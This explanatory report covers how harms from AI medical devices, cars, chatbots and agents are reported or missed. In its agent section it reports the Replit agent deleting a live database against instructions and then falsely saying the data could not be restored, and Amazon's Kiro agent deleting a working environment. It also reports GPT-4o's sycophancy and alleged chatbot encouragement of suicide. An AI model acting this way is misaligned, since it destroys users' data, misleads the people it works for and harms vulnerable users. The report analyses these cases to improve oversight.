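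However, the reporting rules might explain it. Manufacturers must report even harmless malfunctions if a recurrence could cause serious harm, but they generally have to report a user's mistake with a working device only if it may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Harmless mistakes would then mostly stay out of the database, so the mistakes that do appear there would look unusually dangerous.

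Some of the use problems also look like design problems. Five people had a heart attack while a home heart monitor showed a normal heart rhythm. Heart rhythm can be normal during a heart attack, and the manufacturer attributed the events to use error because the labelling stated that the device could not detect heart attacks. One of the five patients wrote that they delayed going to hospital because "it said nothing was wrong". If a warning beside the result would have made that delay less likely, the software contributed to the harm under the definition used here, even though it read the heart rhythm correctly.

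### When a report blames the device for a person's mistake

The record can also make software look more harmful than it is. In January 2019 a hospital patient got a reassuring result from HeartFlow, a program that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan. The patient later had serious chest pain, and a further scan showed that the result had been wrong. The company reported the event as an injury, but its investigation concluded that an analyst had made a mistake and that the software had worked properly.

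Babic and colleagues found similar cases among the reports on Dario's glucose monitor. One user had used expired test strips, and another realised that the mistake was his own. The only two events recorded as deaths in their sample were also in reports on this monitor. In both, a family member had called the company to say that the user had died, with no indication that the monitor was involved.

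These cases suggest that records don't always understate the role of software. Anyone who added up the deaths and injuries would blame AI for several harms it probably didn't cause. But the conclusion about the analyst came from HeartFlow, and nobody independent checked it. Even a software error need not be an AI error, because the program uses deep learning to trace the arteries on the scan and a physics model to calculate the flow.

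Babic and colleagues suggest independent investigations of serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report. These would improve the records but also delay them.

### Errors that no single patient can reveal

Even perfect reports about individual patients would miss many AI errors. Suppose a program estimates an 80% chance that a patient has a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. Babic and colleagues ask whether that is a malfunction. Nobody can tell from one patient, because one in five such patients will be healthy if the estimate is right.

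Now suppose the program gives the same 80% estimate to each of 100 patients, and only 30 of them have the disease. If the estimates were right, about 80 would be ill, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4

Thirty is more than 12 standard deviations too low, so chance can't plausibly explain it, and the program has failed.

The program raised false alarms for 70 healthy patients, and it would have raised about 20 even if it had worked. The failure therefore produced about 50 extra false alarms, but a reviewer could not tell from the charts which ones they were, as with the doses missed after a software update. A doctor who saw only one of the 70 patients would have no reason to report anything.

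An error this large would show up in a much smaller group, but smaller errors take more patients to detect. If 75% of the patients were ill instead of 80%, it would take about 250 patients for the difference to reach two standard deviations. Few doctors see that many patients with the same estimate, and fewer keep track of what happened to all of them.

An AI device can also become less accurate without any change to its program. Babic and colleagues describe two ways this can happen:

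- In concept drift, the relationship between patients' characteristics and their health changes. A hospital might use a program built for general admissions to decide who gets an intensive care bed, where the same symptoms can mean something different.
- In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes. Their example is a glucose monitor trained on obese younger men and then used by older men who aren't obese.

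Another kind of error appears only when someone compares similar patients. For example, a skin cancer program might learn to look for a strong contrast between a mole and the skin around it, and so flag harmless moles more often in pale patients. A doctor who looked at just one of these patients would take the error for an ordinary false alarm.

An accurate program can still mislead people. Some statistical models express risk as log odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of having a disease divided by the chance of not having it. On that scale, 50% is 0 and 80% is about 1.4. A doctor who misread 1.4 as a low risk would make the wrong decision even though the calculation was right. Babic and colleagues note that there would be no adverse event to report in such a case, even under a broad reading of the term.

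Missing information limits the patterns researchers can find by combining many reports. All 943 reports that Babic and colleagues studied lacked the location of the event, so nobody could use them to check whether a device did worse in one hospital than in another. The date was missing from 32%, compared with 22% for devices in general, and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with 13%. The database also has no record of the patients for whom the device worked.

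Doctors may simply stop using a bad program. Babic and colleagues imagine emergency doctors who find a triage tool unhelpful and ignore it. The doctors probably wouldn't think of its unhelpfulness as a malfunction, so the manufacturer and the FDA wouldn't hear about it.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months on significant changes to the training data or the conditions of use, and check for unstable results. They acknowledge that patients' characteristics can change without the manufacturer knowing. The American Hospital Association has also urged the FDA to update adverse event reporting so that it captures problems specific to AI, such as unstable algorithms, according to 24x7.

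### The TruDi navigation system

The best-known claims about injuries from AI devices come from Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026. Using the FDA's list of 1,357 AI devices, Reuters found at least 1,401 reports about them from 2021 to October 2025. At least 115 of those reports, or 8%, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming.

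The 115 could include software problems unrelated to AI. They could also leave out AI errors, since a surgeon who reports that an instrument was in the wrong place may not mention software.

Much of the investigation concerns TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. It had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added AI to the system. Until then the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury, and since then it has received at least 100.

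The reports from late 2021 to November 2025 describe injuries to at least 10 people, mostly in operations where TruDi allegedly gave the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument. In one case a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both are suing. One says the product was arguably safer before the company added AI.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the injuries and either TruDi or its AI. It said the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits and says in court filings that it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

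Integra is right that the reports don't prove causation, but its description of them is too dismissive. An allegation that the system displayed the wrong position is a specific claim that investigators could check if the system had kept a detailed log.

The rise from 8 reports to at least 100 does not by itself show that reports became more frequent per operation, because surgeons may also have used TruDi more often. There were fewer than three reports a year before the change and about 25 a year afterwards. Suppose surgeons used TruDi in 2,000 operations a year for the first three years and 20,000 a year for the next four (invented figures). The rate would have been about 1.3 reports per thousand operations both before the change (8 in 6,000) and after it (100 in 80,000). If use had stayed at 2,000 operations a year, the rate would have risen to 12.5 per thousand, more than nine times the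 earlier rate.

We don't know which is closer to the truth, because Reuters didn't have the number of operations. Reporting habits may also have changed. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and publicity about a lawsuit can prompt people to report events they otherwise wouldn't have.

Even a clear rise in the rate wouldn't show that the AI was responsible. According to Acclarent, the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. A different part of the system could be responsible for showing where an instrument is. The same update may have changed other software. A better test would compare the rate per operation at hospitals that installed the update with the rate at similar hospitals that kept the old version over the same period.

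Reuters also found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to problems with how data was displayed, and had told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some of the incidents. It declined to explain fully what had happened in each. Medtronic may well be right that the AI worked in the other 15 cases, but a display that hides a correct result or makes it confusing is still a software problem.

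### Recalls of AI devices

Manufacturers have recalled roughly one in 20 AI devices, though the exact count depends on the study.

| Source | AI devices studied | Devices with a recall | Number of recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 |
| *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | Not counted |
| JAMA Health Forum study, via MedTech Dive | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |

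The studies used different lists of devices and ended on different dates. A device authorized a month before a study ended has had little time for problems to appear, so adding many new devices can lower the percentage recalled. A few products account for many of the recalls. In the data from Lin and colleagues, one device had 27 recalls, nearly a quarter of the total. The same fault can also count more than once if it affects several devices, as seems to have happened with a lubricating grease that spoiled images.

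Lin and colleagues attribute 85 of the 113 recalls (75%) to software. Studies of medical devices in general have found only 9% to 15%, but a higher share is expected for products that are mostly software. Here too, the software at fault was not necessarily AI. The faults included flipped images and wrong doses, but also machines that took too long to start.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls* (2026) examines which problems were associated with a higher risk of recall. Ren, Zheng and colleagues combined MAUDE reports with manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. They expressed the risk as a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly recalls occur in two groups of otherwise similar devices. A ratio of 3 means that, at any given time, a device in one group is three times as likely to be recalled as one in the other.

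The ratio was 3.33 for devices with reported use problems (95% credible interval 0.97 to 10.71) and 3.09 for those with a report that contained insufficient information (0.90 to 12.87). Under the researchers' model, each interval has a 95% chance of containing the true ratio, so the data are compatible with no increase or with a more than tenfold one. The researchers treated a ratio as evidence of higher risk if the model gave at least an 80% probability that it was above 1, which is a fairly lenient threshold. If the second ratio is right, thin reports may leave out serious faults.

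These estimates are based on small numbers of devices. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with use problems and 9 of the 18 with insufficient information. A European safety notice also may not predict a US recall, because the notice tells customers about a manufacturer's corrective action, and both may be responses to the same fault. The researchers recorded whether a problem had been reported by August 2024, but they don't say that the report had to come before the recall.

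The idea that poorly tested devices have more recalls has somewhat more support. In the same study, manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study, compared with 2.6% of those with one. The JAMA Health Forum study also found more recalls among devices without clinical validation, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, MedTech Dive reported. However, publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices and had more than 90% of the recalls. They also validated their devices less often, so the effect of testing is hard to separate from other differences between companies.

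### Who should answer for generative AI

The FDA is considering how to regulate devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It had not authorized any as of September 2026, MedTech Dive reported. In August it published a discussion paper for comment. The paper is not guidance and does not propose a change in policy, according to the FDA page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

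The paper suggests judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. A single conversation could move between levels, as in the example in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) of a tool that begins with general information and becomes more directive. If the patient is harmed, a report that names only the device would not show which kind of advice the patient had followed.

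Because generative AI can receive and produce almost anything, nobody can test every case in advance. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, such as repeated tests and reviews of samples by clinicians. This would be risky if the monitoring relied mainly on incoming reports, because little can be learned about AI errors from individual reports. Lenz adds that the FDA may need new legal powers for some of these ideas, and that it has been reluctant to let later evidence make up for gaps at authorization.

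The FDA has also lost some of the people who could do this work. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of its main units were laid off or chose to leave in 2025. A government spokesperson said the agency continued to recruit experts and applied the same standards as before.

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Much of the disagreement is about responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to answer for the safety and performance of these devices, saying that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. The medical ethicist Kellie Owens told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well but don't always do so, and that hospitals should vet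 the tools and use them responsibly.

Business groups worry more about the effects of bad rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging devices by how independently they operate and how much harm they could do, but warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. In response to an earlier FDA request, the device makers' association AdvaMed opposed new monitoring rules that would duplicate existing ones and argued that no single approach would suit every AI device, MedTech Dive reported.

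A device may also run on a model that another company built and can change. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential information about their models to use when reviewing devices. The company selling the device would still have to show that it is safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

Developers have the most access to the software, but if they were made responsible, they would still need information from hospitals. A developer can see that its program gave thousands of patients an 80% chance of disease, but usually can't see how many of them turned out to have it. A hospital can find that out for its own patients, but there may be too few of them to reveal an error in the program's estimates.

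## Chatbots, automated cars and AI agents: how harm is traced to them or missed

Companies that make automated cars, chatbots and AI agents usually have detailed logs of what their software did, but know much less about who got hurt. In the United States, a regulator requires carmakers to connect the two after a serious crash. Nobody does this routinely for chatbots, where most of the evidence comes from lawsuits. When an AI agent breaks something, the company running it often writes the only account of what went wrong.

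### Reporting car crashes without assigning blame

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required carmakers and robotaxi operators to report certain crashes involving two kinds of system. Driver assistance ("Level 2") steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

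| System | Crashes that companies must report | Deadline after learning of the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car | 5 days |
| Automated driving | Any of the above, or a vehicle needs towing | 5 days |
| Automated driving | Less serious crashes with more than about $1,000 of property damage, and some smaller ones | 15th of the next month |

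The duty to report applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The company must report even if nobody suspects the software, and it must report allegations it hasn't verified. A medical device manufacturer, by contrast, has to judge whether its product may have contributed to an injury. A carmaker that reports late or leaves out information can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

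But a company can report only the crashes it knows about. Tesla's cars send it crash data over the mobile network, which requires a signal and an undamaged antenna. Tesla mostly gets this data when a crash sets off an airbag or a similar device, such as a seat-belt tensioner, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Across all makes of car, airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record. Nobody knows what share of its own cars' crashes Tesla learns about, but NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot on for which the cars had sent the company no data.

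Many crashes that don't set off an airbag are too minor for the order anyway, but a car can seriously injure a cyclist without setting one off.

Most other makers of driver assistance know even less, because they rely mainly on customers to tell them about a crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with better data may therefore report more crashes than its competitors. Companies also don't have to say how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can turn the reports into crash rates.

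Some of Tesla's crash reports reached NHTSA months late. NHTSA opened an audit in August 2025, and Tesla blamed a data collection problem that it said it had fixed (Claims Journal, 2025). Tesla took seven months, until June 2024, to report a fatal crash in November 2023 involving Full Self-Driving, its more advanced driver assistance system. The day after filing the report, Tesla began work on an update to the software that detects when glare or dust is blinding the cameras, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). NHTSA doesn't say whether the report prompted the work.

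By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes of this kind. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data storage and labelling had kept the company from consistently identifying crashes that happened with the system on. NHTSA thinks this could have led to underreporting.

The public sees less than the regulator because companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the description of the crash. In a June 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators complained that only Tesla regularly makes such requests. They also objected that Tesla's own safety statistics count a crash only if Full Self-Driving was on within five seconds of it. If a driver takes over because the car is heading for a barrier but still hits it eight seconds later, Tesla's statistics leave out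 the crash, although it belongs in NHTSA's data. According to the letter, NHTSA says the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies.

### Inattentive drivers and Autopilot

By August 2023, in its largest investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. It set aside 489 of them for reasons such as another driver being at fault or Autopilot being off, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). In 131 cases there wasn't enough information to tell what had happened.

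In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver could have seen in time to avoid it or brake. In 109 crashes, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of these it was at least five seconds. In a group of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash. A police officer at any of these crashes could reasonably have recorded that the driver was inattentive.

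NHTSA agreed that the drivers were inattentive but also asked why. Drivers had crashed while passing Tesla's attention checks. The agency compared Autopilot with other companies' systems and concluded that it gave drivers too much confidence and did too little to keep them watching the road. In another 111 crashes, drivers had apparently switched off the automatic steering without realising it when they turned the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. Like the dose box that changed its units, this design made it easy for users to make a mistake.

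The agency counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" apparently played a role. In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot, more than two million in the United States, to strengthen the warnings. Gaps in Tesla's data made it unclear how often cars crash with Autopilot on, so the investigation didn't show that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall.

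### Chatbot harms and the courts

A car crash happens at a particular time and place, and police often attend. Harm from a chatbot can develop over months of private conversations that the family may learn about only afterwards.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents later found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. Fortune (2025) reported that he first asked for help with homework and later wrote about his mental health. According to his parents' lawsuit, he told the chatbot in December 2024 that he was thinking of suicide. They allege that it later offered to help with a suicide note and advised him not to tell them about an earlier attempt. They blame the chatbot's humanlike manner and its tendency to agree with users, which they call "deliberate design choices."

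OpenAI replied in court that the full conversations show ChatGPT did not cause the teenager's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. It also said he was taking a medication that could worsen such thoughts. OpenAI submitted the transcripts under seal, so reporters couldn't check either side's account against them (the news report *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* describes the filing).

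Both sides could be right about the facts they cite. Someone can have been at risk for years and also be pushed further by a chatbot, and a program can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give a dangerous answer. It is harder to establish whether a realistic alternative design would have made the death less likely, because a court can look for evidence in the conversations but can't rerun them with a different chatbot.

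Seven more lawsuits, filed in November 2025, allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning too ready to flatter and agree (MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025)). In September 2026, victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, filed 30 lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had induced the attacker to carry it out, according to a Guardian report quoted by the plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson (2026). Florida's attorney general investigated ChatGPT's role in an April 2025 shooting in the state. OpenAI said the chatbot had given only factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

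Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. These eight allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice, coaches people to kill themselves and helps users plan violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). All the incidents may predate the teen version OpenAI introduced in August, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states doubt that this version is any safer, and the watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of its protections don't work as intended.

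The states are suing under consumer protection law, so their cases depend largely on whether OpenAI misled people about safety. A family suing over a death has to show what caused it, which is harder.

Lawsuits give a very incomplete picture of the harm. They require a victim or relative who finds the conversations, suspects the chatbot and can get a lawyer. A user who slowly becomes isolated, or stops a treatment on the chatbot's advice and gets a little worse, is unlikely to sue. Lawsuits also miss any deaths that chatbots prevent. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had roughly 850 million weekly users that December, so the same rate would be about 1.3 million people. Some people in a group that large would die by suicide whatever the chatbot said, so individual cases can't show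 whether the chatbot raises or lowers the number of deaths.

### How developers missed their own faults

Developers can see far more conversations than any user can, but two developers have said they failed to recognise a fault that users were already complaining about.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people excessively. Users posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and supporting decisions to stop taking medication. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The update had done well in automated tests, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. On 28 April, OpenAI began returning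 users to the previous version.

Anthropic took much longer to trace three bugs that made its model Claude give worse answers in August and September 2025. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first bug appeared on 5 August and sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could make the model skip the most likely next word. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made the first bug much more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

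Users had been complaining since early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The three bugs also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. If a user's request went to the wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too, so some people had repeated trouble while others saw nothing wrong.

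Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults. The word-skipping bug could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were running, much like the Therac-25 faults that disappeared when engineers looked for them. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the first bug appeared, and finished installing the fix on its own services on 16 September.

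OpenAI's fault was easier to notice because every user got the same change at about the same time. If the flattery had increased a little with each update over a year, users would have had no sudden change to complain about, and a test comparing each version with the last might have found nothing. The lawsuits allege something closer to this gradual case about GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released almost a year before the April update.

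Both companies published these accounts voluntarily. No one can tell how many similar faults other developers found but did not disclose, or never found.

### When an AI agent uses someone's account

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands or editing files, often through the account of the person who gave it the task. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to free up storage space and it deletes a folder of customer records. Unless the company has set up separate accounts or labels for agents, the system will record the deletion under the engineer's name.

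The best-documented dispute over who is to blame for an agent's action involves Amazon. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at the company's cloud business the previous December. Engineers had let Kiro fix a problem, and it deleted a working environment to rebuild it. Amazon called the cause "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said only one service, a tool for tracking spending, had gone down in one region, and that no customers had asked about it.

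Amazon told the newspaper that by default Kiro asks for permission before acting, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" (*Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*). Amazon also argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual command. Gizmodo objected that an AI agent, not a person, had done it.

Amazon's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Tighter permissions would probably have prevented the interruption, but so would an agent that never deletes a working system without asking, so the loose permissions and the agent's behavior were both causes. To find out whether the AI made much difference, Amazon would have to compare how often, per thousand tasks, agents and engineers with the same permissions do something destructive. Outsiders can't make this comparison because Amazon never published its internal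 report, and the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

Amazon has blamed software for a failure, but in a case where there was no user to blame. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company attributed a larger, 15-hour outage in October 2025 to a bug in its automation software.

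Another company described a similar event differently. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted his live database, despite instructions not to change anything. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate live databases from those used for development. Replit could also have called it a permissions problem, since the agent had access to the live database. The agent's false answer shows that investigators could be misled if they ask an agent what it did instead of checking the logs.

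### Faults in AI-written code

Harm is even harder to trace to an AI when the AI wrote the faulty program weeks before the harm occurred. Version-control software, which programmers use to track changes, records who submitted each line of code. That is normally the engineer, even if an AI wrote the line.

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had met to discuss a series of outages, and that an internal briefing listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor. Earlier that month Amazon's shopping site had failed for some customers, which the company attributed to "a software code deployment", according to Fortune (2026). That description would be accurate whether a person or an AI tool wrote the code. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that an engineering team's error had caused that incident. It also said the Financial Times had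 corrected some of its initial claims.

Researchers at Georgia Tech have tried to count the security flaws that come from AI-written code. Their project, Vibe Security Radar, starts with publicly listed flaws, traces each one from its fix back to the change that introduced it, and checks that change for signs of an AI tool, such as a note naming the tool as co-author. The researchers attributed a few dozen of the flaws published in early 2026 to AI this way. They think the true number is several times higher, because many tools leave no such note and programmers can delete the notes that other tools leave.

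Even a complete count of flaws in AI-written code wouldn't show that AI writes less secure code than people do. AI now writes a large share of new code, so it would account for many flaws even if its code had fewer per line. To compare the two fairly, researchers would also need to know how much AI-written and human-written code is in use, and they can't tell without the missing notes.

### Incident databases built from the news

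Several public databases record AI incidents of every kind. The largest studies draw on the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. All three rely heavily on news reports, so they mostly contain events that a journalist could discover and describe.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,331 incidents from these databases in which AI harmed a child or could have. The most common specific harm was sexualization, with 316 incidents, many involving fake nude images, while 79 incidents involved addiction or compulsive use. The researchers caution that these counts don't show sexualization is the bigger problem, because harms such as dependence build up in private and rarely produce a single event to report.

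Two of their examples show the difference. At a high school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The error was obvious within minutes, and there were witnesses. In the other case, a 14-year-old formed a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot over several months before he died by suicide. Jiao and colleagues point out that such a conversation can end in harm even if no single reply breaks a safety rule. The case reached the databases because he died, and probably would not have if he had instead become withdrawn and failed his exams.

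The study also classified the main failure in each incident. It attributed 779 of the 1,331 (59%) to how people deployed, governed or used the system, 297 to misuse, and only 196 (15%) to the behavior of the model itself. Part of this result comes from the method, because when a report described several failures, the researchers recorded only the one closest to the harm. An air accident investigator who followed the same rule would usually record the pilot's error. The researchers agreed only moderately when they classified incidents separately, and they treat the classification as provisional.

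Rising incident counts are also hard to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a count depends on how likely people are to report an incident, how much they use the systems, and how often each use does harm. They tried to separate the last two for conversations in which US users sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

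| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share handled badly | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, the number of bad conversations rose by two-thirds, or 1.6 million, while the risk in each conversation fell by almost half. The total alone would suggest that chatbots were becoming more dangerous, while the risk alone would hide the extra bad conversations. Neither trend could be seen in the databases, since the OECD monitor had only one matching case in 2024 and three in 2025 after the researchers removed duplicates and general news stories.

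The estimates are very rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbot. The share of conversations handled badly comes from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, so it is probably too high for ordinary ones. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty, their model gave a 59% probability that use was rising while the risk per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that both were rising. The remaining 31% covered outcomes too close to classify.

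### Legal duties to report AI incidents

Mengesha and colleagues found only three places that had passed laws requiring reports of AI incidents by May 2026: the European Union, California and New York.

| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health | Since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
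| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems and organisations that use them | A serious incident that the system caused or probably caused | Planned for August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most powerful kind | A catastrophe, a death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights, or a model dangerously deceiving its developer | Since January 2026 |
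| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, a security breach or loss of control | From January 2027 |

California gives developers 15 days to report, and New York will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar law takes effect in Illinois at the start of 2027. The list of three also leaves out NHTSA's order, which covers a narrower subject but has a much lower reporting threshold.

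California counts a single incident as a catastrophe only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would almost certainly not count, and neither would the interruption at Amazon or the bugs in Claude. From July 2027, a separate California law, SB 243, will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those reports will give some idea of how many users are in distress, but not of what happened to them.

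The European definition of a serious incident includes a single death, even if the AI led to it only indirectly. But the company usually has to judge first whether its system played a part. A developer that believes its chatbot did not contribute to a user's death may conclude that it has nothing to report. A carmaker must report a fatal crash if its driver assistance was on, even if it believes the system did not contribute.

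## Finding failures without waiting for someone to blame the software

Some software failures can be found even if nobody suspects the software. Investigators can look for problems that are unusually common with one product, for traces of mistakes in a system's logs, or for differences between two versions of a program. Drug regulators and hospitals have tested several of these methods and published the results. For AI systems, most of these methods are still proposals.

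### Screening reports for unusual patterns

Drug regulators receive too many reports to investigate each one, so they use statistics to decide where to look. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which is the share of a drug's reports linked to a particular problem, divided by the same share for other drugs (Rothman, Lanes and Sacks, 2004, *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio*). The calculation also works for devices.

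Suppose 40 of the 400 reports about an infusion pump have a software code, compared with 2% of the reports about other products. The ratio is

(40 / 400) / 0.02 = 5

But reporters often choose a code for a symptom, such as "Pumping Stopped", when the cause was software. Suppose they do this for three-quarters of the pump's software problems. The effect on the ratio depends on whether they do the same for other products. The table assumes 100,000 reports about other products.

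| Miscoding of software problems | This pump | Other products | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 400 (10%) | 2,000 of 100,000 (2%) | 5 (3.7 to 6.7) |
| Three-quarters, this pump only | 10 of 400 (2.5%) | 2,000 of 100,000 (2%) | 1.25 (0.7 to 2.3) |
| Three-quarters, all products | 10 of 400 (2.5%) | 500 of 100,000 (0.5%) | 5 (2.7 to 9.3) |

The intervals use a standard approximation. With no miscoding, for example, the limits are 5 divided by 1.35 and 5 multiplied by 1.35, because

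exp(1.96 × √(1/40 − 1/400 + 1/2,000 − 1/100,000)) ≈ 1.35

If reporters miscode reports about all products equally, the ratio is still 5, but it is less certain because it is based on 10 cases instead of 40. If they miscode only reports about this pump, the signal almost disappears. That could easily happen, because manufacturers file most device reports and may have different coding habits.

Analysts can find possible software failures by screening reports for symptoms. If "Pumping Stopped" is five times as common in reports about one pump as in reports about other pumps, someone should find out why, whether or not any report mentions software.

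Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, tried the method on 15 new drugs with many reports in the UK. They counted a signal if a drug had at least three reports of a problem, a ratio of at least 2, and a result that chance was unlikely to explain. Of the 481 signals they found, 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the patient's illness, and 17%, or about 80, needed further evaluation.

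In a larger test, *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), the European Medicines Agency looked back at 405 important side effects that had been added to drugs' official product information between 2003 and 2007. Statistical screening would have flagged 217 of them (54%) earlier than the usual methods did, by an average of almost two and a half years. It would have flagged 79 later and missed 109 during the study. Staff would have had to assess about seven signals for each side effect caught early.

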